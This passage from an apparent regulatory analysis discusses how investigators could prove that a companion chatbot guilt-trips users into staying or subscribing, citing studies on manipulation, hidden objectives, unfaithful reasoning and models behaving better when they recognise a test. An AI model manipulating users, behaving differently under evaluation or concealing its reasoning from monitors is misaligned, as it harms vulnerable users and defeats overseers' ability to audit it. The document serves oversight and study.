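The result is zero if the goal makes the model equally pushy with everyone. For the nine open models, it was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress, so the models singled out customers who had disclosed these problems. They didn't single out customers who said they had nobody to talk to. Companion apps could still target lonely users, because a chatbot can exploit loneliness much more easily when someone is saying goodnight than in a conversation about an airline voucher.

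In an invented version for the goodbye case, the system prompt contains the line "keep the user engaged". The investigator runs 1,000 farewells in each of four situations and counts the guilt trips:

| | With the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| User has said she is lonely | 40% | 12% |
| User has said she has friends staying | 15% | 10% |

The line raises the rate by 28 points for lonely users and by 5 for the others, so the targeting effect is 23 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The company's staff wrote the line, which connects the pattern to something they did, even though nobody asked the chatbot to use guilt.

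The investigator can test other suspicions by changing other parts of the prompt. If the false warning about lost history disappears once the user says she has already subscribed, its purpose is probably to sell subscriptions. If guilt trips become rarer when the investigator deletes a stored note about her husband's death, the chatbot is drawing on her bereavement. Each test also needs an unrelated change for comparison, such as deleting a line about spelling, because any edit to a prompt can alter the replies a little.

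The cleanest method is to copy a conversation just before the reply to "goodnight", change one detail in the copy, and generate a few hundred replies from each version. This requires control over the prompt and memory. With an ordinary account, the Lisbon authority can change only what the user says and whether she pays.

The same method can test a company's precautions. When Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect users' autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points out of 10. An instruction to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation raised them by only 0.70 and 0.36. If one instruction can lower these scores that much, a company that never tried one will struggle to argue that it took appropriate measures.

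Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for these experiments. Jiang and colleagues trained software to detect replies that exploited a customer's disclosure, and it was right 79% of the time. But when the system prompt told the model to hide its goal, the software could no longer reliably distinguish pressure that came from the operator from pressure that came from the model's default behavior. A regulator that wants to show the operator was responsible therefore needs the system prompt or an experiment.

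### What 3,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose the company runs 3,000 test conversations, finds no manipulation and offers this as its defence. If each conversation had a chance *p* of containing manipulation, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 100,000 conversations in every 100 million. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean conversations, so the company would need about three million of them to lower it to one in a million.

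The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the company ran 30 scripts a hundred times each, it may have learned a lot about those 30 situations but nothing about others. In the worst case, the 3,000 conversations count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%.

Manipulation is even harder to detect when the model targets particular users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If the model manipulates only gullible users, and they make up 2% of the company's simulated users, just 60 of the 3,000 conversations test for it. Even if the company finds no manipulation in those 60, the model could still be manipulating gullible users in nearly 5% of their conversations. The company would learn much more by making all 3,000 simulated users gullible.

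A regulator has an easier task than someone trying to show that a chatbot never manipulates people, because it only has to prove that manipulation happens. But if testing finds only a few manipulative replies, the regulator can estimate only roughly how common they are. Two manipulative replies in 3,000 could mean anywhere from about 8,000 to 240,000 in every 100 million conversations.

### Objections to the results

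Companies will first object that the prompts were unrealistic. In ImpactBench, the simulated users had secret instructions to provoke a failure. Experts who read 86 of the conversations judged the pressure on the model significant or extreme in 71% of them, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against treating their failure rates as rates in ordinary use. A guilt trip would be weak evidence if it appeared only after five attempts to provoke it, and much stronger evidence if it followed a plain "goodnight". Some pressure is realistic, though, because distressed people do ask chatbots for reassurance again and again.

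Even a realistic test measures the rate of manipulation per farewell, not per conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If people say goodbye to the companion app about as often as they do on Flourish, guilt that appears in 32% of farewells would appear in fewer than 4% of conversations.

Simulated users may also behave unlike people. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than in those with real ones. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, expect their test to understate the problem, because they stopped at 12 turns and real attachments can develop over months. To reduce both errors, an investigator could replay the openings of real conversations and check a sample of the results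 with volunteers.

A third dispute will be over how replies are scored. Singh and colleagues had two LLM judges score every reply from 0 to 3. The judges ranked the eight models almost identically, but one scored 52% of replies as 0 and the other only 9%. Their verdicts also differed on ten of 24 comparisons between escalating and control conversations. A regulator that relied on one judge could therefore lose simply because the company used the other.

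Human labellers also disagree. In Jiang and colleagues' study, they agreed closely on whether a reply pushed an option, but less closely on whether it exploited what the customer had disclosed. Asking narrow, factual questions, such as whether a reply says that the app will delete the user's history, helps reduce disagreement.

Finally, the company may update the chatbot during the test without announcing it. If investigators test lonely users in March and the others in April, an update in between could account for the entire difference in results. They should alternate between the two groups within the same hours. They can also send the same 50 goodbye messages every morning, because a sudden jump in the results would suggest an update. If the regulator uses a November test to prove what the app did to a user in June, the company could fairly object unless the regulator can show that the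 model and prompt are still the same.

### Models that recognise a test

AI developers and independent researchers report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. A low rate of guilt trips may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test. Singh and colleagues saw no sign in the replies that any model had detected a possible test, but a model can do so without mentioning it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not determine how much such recognition affected their results, and they note that it might also cause a model to misbehave.

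An investigator can check whether a chatbot behaves differently under test by comparing the test results with the company's logs. If the chatbot tries to make users feel guilty in 32% of real farewells but 3% of simulated ones, something about the simulation is changing its behaviour. The investigator can then replay real conversations with and without a hint that they are tests, such as a user name containing the word "test". If adding the hint alone cuts the rate from 32% to 4%, the chatbot behaves differently when a conversation contains signs of a test.

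The European Commission's example of a system that deceives by behaving well only under evaluation comes from computer simulations of evolution. A researcher tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced too quickly there. The survivors were organisms that stopped reproducing whenever they were in the test environment. They had no intentions, so the example fits the Commission's view that deception does not require intent.

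A system that changes its behaviour when tested fits Article 5(1)(a) less well. The system in the example misleads its testers, but the ban concerns techniques that distort someone's decision and so lead to significant harm. A regulator could argue that the distorted decision was the tester's, who approved an unsafe product, and that users suffered the harm. The wording may allow this, since it covers harm to "another person", but the argument is strained. It seems safer to use the change in behaviour to explain why the company's clean test results prove so little, and to build the case on what the chatbot told users.

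### What deeper access adds

In March 2025 Anthropic reported an exercise that tested how much access to a model's training data and internal workings helps investigators. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to write whatever the systems that score replies in training would supposedly rate highly, even when those ratings were mistaken. For instance, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It had also learned not to admit the objective.

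Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model through an API, and failed. The successful teams searched the training documents, looked for recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity, and got the model to reveal information by having it write the user's side of a conversation.

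This supports giving regulators deep access, but four teams is a tiny sample, and the training documents explicitly described the scoring systems' supposed preferences. In the companion app, the closest equivalent to those documents would be the reward definitions and the scored replies. If those are available, a regulator may learn more from reading them than from months of work on the weights.

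Later results are mixed. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent given the same puzzle found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it could pool findings from many attempts. In tests on AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours, an AI investigator did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but less.

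Control over the system prompt and memory, and enough capacity to run thousands of conversations, may be more useful to a regulator than access to the weights, which is encouraging for regulators with few staff. When the European Commission demands access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation, it can specify how fast that access must be.

In all these exercises, someone had planted a behaviour and knew the right answer. A regulator doesn't know whether the companion app's model has any single hidden objective. The model may just have learned many habits from romance novels.

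### Written reasoning and internal activity as evidence

The companion's written reasoning might contain the line "she is lonely, so guilt will keep her here" just before a reply that guilt-trips the user. Like the reasoning in Williams and colleagues' experiment, this line may not reflect what produced the reply, even though it looks like a confession.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. OpenAI found in the same year that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning could teach it to cheat without writing about it. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is not manipulating anyone, especially if the company rewarded or penalised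 the model for its written reasoning during training.

Incriminating reasoning is more useful, because an investigator can check whether it affected the reply. Suppose the investigator deletes the sentence about loneliness from the reasoning and generates the reply again 500 times. If the share of replies that use guilt drops from 80% to 20%, the sentence was helping to produce it. If the share stays the same, the sentence had little effect. It also matters who asked for the reasoning. Yue and colleagues instructed their models to write private thoughts and scored them along with the replies, so a model could get a higher manipulation score for something no user saw.

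Evidence from inside the model is harder to interpret. As a model processes text, it computes millions of numbers called activations, and researchers can find patterns in them that correspond to particular concepts. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found that disclosures from emotionally vulnerable users push a model's activations away from the pattern that corresponds to its usual assistant persona. A company could use that finding in its defense, because a model's drift into the role of a needy friend is not clear evidence of an attempt to keep users online.

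An activation pattern that merely occurs alongside guilt trips would not show what the guilt trips are for. If suppressing the pattern stopped the guilt trips, that would be stronger evidence, but it would mostly confirm what testers can show more simply by changing the user's message. Activations are most useful where ordinary tests are unreliable. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, researchers can try to suppress the pattern associated with that detection and see whether the guilt trips return.

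The company's expert would reply that interfering with a model's activations can produce behaviour that no customer would see. The regulator would therefore have to show that suppressing unrelated patterns by the same amount does not also produce guilt trips.

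## Experiments on people

Only an experiment on people can show whether a chatbot's guilt trip changes what they do. Such an experiment measures the model's efficacy, or how far contact with it changes people's beliefs or behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Google DeepMind has run the most elaborate experiments on manipulation so far. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine of them, with 10,101 participants in total. Each experiment covered one subject (public policy, personal finance or health) in one country (Britain, the United States or India).

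Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a proposed policy or on how to split money between two investment funds. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- **Cards.** Participants read fixed cards that favoured one side. This was the control group.
- **Covert goal.** Participants chatted with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side, but not to deceive them or make things up.
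- **Covert goal plus cues.** The same model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, give part of their bonus payment to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment plan, or spend it on a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants this at the end.

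DeepMind counted cues only in the policy conversations, because it had checked its LLM judge on that subject. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The percentages in this table are calculated from the counts in the study's appendix, and the numbers in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal plus cues |
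|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

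Odds ratios are easy to misread. With the covert goal alone, 232 people changed sides on a policy and 276 did not, so the odds were 0.84. With the cards they were 0.46, which gives an odds ratio of 1.83. The share of people who changed sides was 31% with the cards and 46% with the covert goal alone, an increase of a little under half, not 83%. A regulator should present the difference in percentage points, because distortion is measured that way and a judge is less likely to misunderstand it.

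On public policy, no outcome differed significantly between the two chat conditions, although one group saw more than three times as many cues as the other. Across all three subjects, the instruction to use cues made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

A count of guilt trips is evidence that a chatbot used the technique, but a regulator needs separate evidence that it affected users. A company that cuts its rate of guilt trips by two thirds also needs separate evidence to claim that its users are now free of undue influence.

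But the study doesn't show that the cues were harmless. The extra cues could plausibly have changed the share of people who switched sides by anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The model also used some cues without being instructed to, so the experiment compared many cues with few, rather than with none. Appeals to guilt and fear were more common in conversations where people did *not* come to agree with the model. Guilt may backfire, or the model may have turned to it when it was already failing to persuade.

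### Why "efficacy" includes honest persuasion

DeepMind calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including one that followed a good argument. The comparison with cards adds another complication, because people can ask questions only of the chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. Conversation itself, which is lawful, probably accounts for some of the 15-point difference between the cards and the covert goal.

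The gap between DeepMind's two chat conditions is therefore the closest measure in its data of a manipulative technique's effect. For changing sides on a policy, that gap is about 4 points and not statistically significant. The odds ratio of 2.10 comes from a different comparison and does not measure the effect of manipulation.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a chatbot with no hidden goal, which the other experiments lack. The 233 participants chose between one good option and three harmful ones in made-up situations, some about purchases and some about personal conflicts. In the personal conflicts, participants moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to a neutral assistant, 42.3% after talking to one with a hidden goal, and 41.5% when that assistant also had a list of psychological tactics. The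 purchases showed a similar pattern, though the paper's abstract and results section give different figures for the neutral assistant (35.8% and 28.3%).

With so few people in each group, Sabour and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of the tactics. Still, their results and DeepMind's both suggest that the hidden goal accounts for most of the chatbot's influence. A regulator may therefore do better to treat the hidden goal as the technique, and to compare a chatbot that secretly pursues a sale with one that does not. This comparison is straightforward when the goal is a line in the system prompt that can be deleted, but harder when the model learned its habits in training.

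### What happened when people tried to leave

De Freitas and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the goodbye case. After auditing six companion apps, they tested the apps' tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then sent a prewritten farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. After that they could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes.

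| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

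All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the friendly goodbye did. The paper's headline claim that such replies raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which was close to zero at baseline. The reply most like the one in the goodbye case had the weakest effect of the five, adding 26 seconds.

Continuing for those 26 seconds was also not much like deciding to stay. In a sample of people who carried on after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite to the chatbot. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggested that they continued out of curiosity and anger. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect.

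The friendly goodbye is also a slightly unfair comparison because it closes the conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" invites the user to ask what it is. A friend's harmless remark when leaving would also invite a question. A better control would be an honest reply that also invites a response, such as a question about tomorrow's plans.

The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues did not expect guilt to work on near-strangers. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply was as effective after five minutes of chat as after 15. This is little evidence about guilt, which probably depends on a relationship, because the reply works through curiosity, which does not.

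In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app. The needy reply raised their average intention to stop using such an app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The "one more thing" reply, by far the most effective at keeping people, did not raise it. Like the mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested, it may therefore draw few complaints. In a 2026 summary of the work, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intent.

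These experiments give a regulator good evidence that replies of this kind change people's behaviour at the moment of leaving. Participants did not have to decide whether to pay, they lost no sleep, and the effects lasted a minute or two.

### Telling misleading influence from honest influence

A large effect does not show that a chatbot used subliminal or manipulative techniques. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to donate a £1 bonus to charity. Claude's strategy was to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and people gave about 15 pence more after talking to Claude than after talking to the canvassers. If the facts were right, this was lawful persuasion.

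Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to isolating the effect of dishonesty. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by about 12 points on a 100-point scale when the standard GPT-4o was allowed to lie, and by under 5 points when it was told to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theory worked about equally well either way.

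Lying accounted for only part of the missing two thirds. Under the truth instruction, the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. A regulator who removed only a chatbot's false statements would therefore leave it with much of its power to mislead. The two versions of GPT-4o also talked to separately recruited groups, which a trial for use in court should avoid.

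In 2025 experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive conversations contained many claims, so the models may have run out of true ones. A company that trains its chatbot to sell can therefore foresee that the chatbot may become less accurate, even if nobody tells it to lie.

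Researchers have mostly measured opinions, which are a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by about 13 percentage points in one study and 20 in the other, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. But across versions of the chatbot, the correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures was close to zero. Instructing the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds, but it was the worst of eight ways to get a signature.

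If the alleged harm comes from people paying, the experiment should measure whether they pay, rather than survey whether they feel more favourable to the paid plan.

### Designing a trial for the goodbye case

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the best existing model for a trial, because it compared the same chatbots with and without instructions to persuade, and people chose a book they expected to receive. The researchers also checked whether people stood by their choices by revealing which books the chatbot had promoted. The share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar then fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1 point among those who had used a search page. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it, which a company would cite in its defence with some justification.

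For the companion app, a regulator would need a trial with these features:

1. **Two versions that differ only in the technique.** The app can generate its replies as usual, and software can then replace any guilt trip with an equally warm goodnight of about the same length.
2. **Random assignment of users.** If the investigator randomised conversations instead, the same woman might get guilt on Monday and a plain goodnight on Tuesday, and Monday could affect Tuesday.
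3. **A plan registered in advance.** It should fix the main outcome, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the method of analysis. Suppose an investigator measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a technique that does nothing. The chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 64%.
4. **A real decision.** Participants should be able to buy the plan with money they would otherwise keep, or go to bed when they like. Payment by the minute would ruin the second of these, which is why De Freitas and colleagues did not tell people that they would earn a bonus for staying.
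5. **Participants like the app's users.** Salvi and colleagues turned away about 65% of applicants because they did not regularly read e-books. A trial of a companion app needs people who use companions, preferably in the evening and at home.

The analysis should count everyone assigned to a version of the chatbot, including those who drop out. Appeals to guilt may drive some people away, and leaving those people out would make these appeals look more effective than they are. Questions about whether participants noticed any steering should come last.

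An experiment could have each participant try both versions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders received secret instructions on each quiz question to steer the participant towards either the right answer or a wrong one, so the same person met honest and dishonest persuasion within minutes. This design needs fewer people and suits quiz questions, but it would not suit a false warning about lost conversations, because anyone who believed the warning would still believe it in the next round.

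### When only a few users are susceptible

The hardest statistical problem is dilution. Suppose 10% of users buy the plan after a plain goodnight. The guilt trip raises the chance of buying by 40 percentage points for 2% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, so 10.8% of users buy the plan after the guilt trip.

The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

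*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who buy without and with the technique. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If 10% buy without the technique and 10.8% buy with it, the formula gives about 22,900 people per group. If the investigator could identify the susceptible users beforehand and test only them, the shares would be 10% and 50%, and the formula would give 17 people per group. The formula is rough for such small groups, and a more exact method would give 20 to 25.

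No screening method is that good, but even a mediocre one helps enormously:

| Share of participants who are susceptible | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no screening) | 0.8 points | 22,900 |
| 10% | 4 points | 1,030 |
| 25% | 10 points | 200 |
| 50% | 20 points | 60 |
| 100% | 40 points | 17 |

A small trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that a company is innocent. With 400 people per group and no screening, a trial would miss the effect in this example about 93% of the time. Yet in an app with two million users, the guilt trip would cause about 16,000 extra purchases.

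To find the susceptible 2%, an investigator could start with the user traits that the app itself responds to. If tests show that the app uses more guilt when its memory contains a note about loneliness, the investigator can recruit users for whom it has stored such a note. Published predictors of susceptibility are a less useful starting point. Costello and colleagues looked for traits that predicted how much a chatbot could change people's belief in conspiracy theories. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age, race, religiosity and political views were not reliable predictors. These results may not carry over to a chatbot's effect on lonely users at bedtime.

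The registered plan has to state which kinds of user will be analyzed. An investigator who finds no effect in a trial on everyone and then searches through forty kinds of user will nearly always find one that seems to have been manipulated.

### Harm that nobody may cause on purpose

Selecting susceptible people for an experiment creates an ethical problem, because they are the people an ethics committee most wants to exclude. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. That was surely right, but as a result their figures may understate how much a manipulative chatbot affects the people the law is most meant to protect.

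Researchers cannot inflict significant harm on participants to prove that a technique causes it. DeepMind therefore used small losses, such as part of a bonus, as a proxy, and says that these fall short of the AI Act's threshold. A trial can show that the technique changes decisions, but the regulator needs other evidence that those decisions lead to significant harm, such as medical research on lost sleep or records of what happened to actual users.

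Trials of covert influence also have to deceive people, at least temporarily. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied chatbots with hidden incentives, describes the usual safeguards. Participants agreed to take part, the scenarios excluded topics such as self-harm, and everyone learned afterwards what the chatbot had been trying to do. A thorough explanation can undo the damage. In Costello's experiments, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims left people believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start.

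*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a discontinued experiment in which researchers at the University of Zurich used covert AI agents to argue with members of a Reddit forum. The setting was far more realistic than a paid survey, but the forum's users had not consented. A regulator that built a case on such an experiment would spend much of the hearing defending its own conduct.

The AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). It also exempts research and testing before a product's launch, except testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). A university that builds a guilt-tripping companion chatbot purely for an experiment is therefore outside the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a). A regulator's trial may not count as "scientific research" if its purpose is to win a case, but a trial that causes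 no significant harm could hardly breach the ban anyway. A company that tries out guilt trips on its paying customers can't rely on either exemption, because its app is already on the market. Data protection law applies to all these experiments.

A gentler kind of trial would remove guilt-inducing messages for people who already receive them, rather than expose volunteers to them. Half of the app's users, chosen at random, would receive plain goodnights for three months, while the rest carried on as before. Nobody would be worse off than without the trial, and the investigator could measure sleep and spending over a realistic period. However, the regulator would knowingly leave half the users exposed to something it suspects is harmful, so an independent committee should be able to stop the trial as soon as the answer is clear.

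### Other countries and longer use

None of DeepMind's participants lived in the EU. Indian participants' behaviour differed significantly from that of the British or the Americans in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the British and the Americans found no significant difference. DeepMind sensibly concludes that results from one place may not hold in another, but these comparisons pooled the people who chatted with those who read cards. A difference could therefore arise because Indians sign more petitions whatever they have just read, even if they are no easier to manipulate.

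The Lisbon authority should still expect a company to argue that tests on American volunteers talking to Jessie in English prove nothing about Portuguese users, so it would be wise to run at least a small trial in Portuguese.

The length of exposure is a bigger gap. Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but the woman in the goodbye case has been talking to her companion for months. Effects could grow as she becomes attached, or shrink as she gets used to the chatbot's sulky replies. There is little evidence on duration. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained one month after a single political conversation with GPT-4o. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), a week-long study of 120 people, reports that the effects of manipulative replies faded more slowly after repeated exposure. I think this result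 would be hard to defend in court, because the measures are composite scores that depend on the study's own mathematical model, and even the neutral replies scored 0.32 for persistence on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Getting the experiment from the company

The company can run a far better experiment than any outsider. It has the real users, the real app and months of history, and an app with two million users can easily supply 22,900 people per group. The company may also have run the experiment already, so the regulator should first ask for every past A/B test that affected replies to farewells, including any the company abandoned.

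If no such test exists, the regulator could ask for a new one, ideally the kind that takes guilt away. The AI Act does not expressly give the AI Office the power to order a new experiment. A company might agree to one because it expects a good result, or offer one as part of the commitments that would close the case. Results from an experiment offered as a commitment would arrive after the investigation had ended, so they would be more useful for checking that the company had fixed the problem than for proving that it had broken the law.

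A company that runs its own trial has many ways to avoid finding an effect. It can stop after a week, measure satisfaction instead of purchases, or average over all users when only lonely ones are at risk. The regulator should therefore write the plan, have an outside statistician assign the users, and receive the raw data at the same time as the company. It should also check a sample of conversations from both groups, because if a software error left the guilt trips in both versions, the trial would find no difference between the groups even if the guilt trips worked.

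A company that refuses the trial will need a better reason than inconvenience, because replacing guilt trips with plain goodnights for half the users costs little and puts nobody at risk. If the company says subscriptions would fall, it is predicting that the guilt trips keep people subscribed. Refusal alone would not prove that the company had manipulated anyone.
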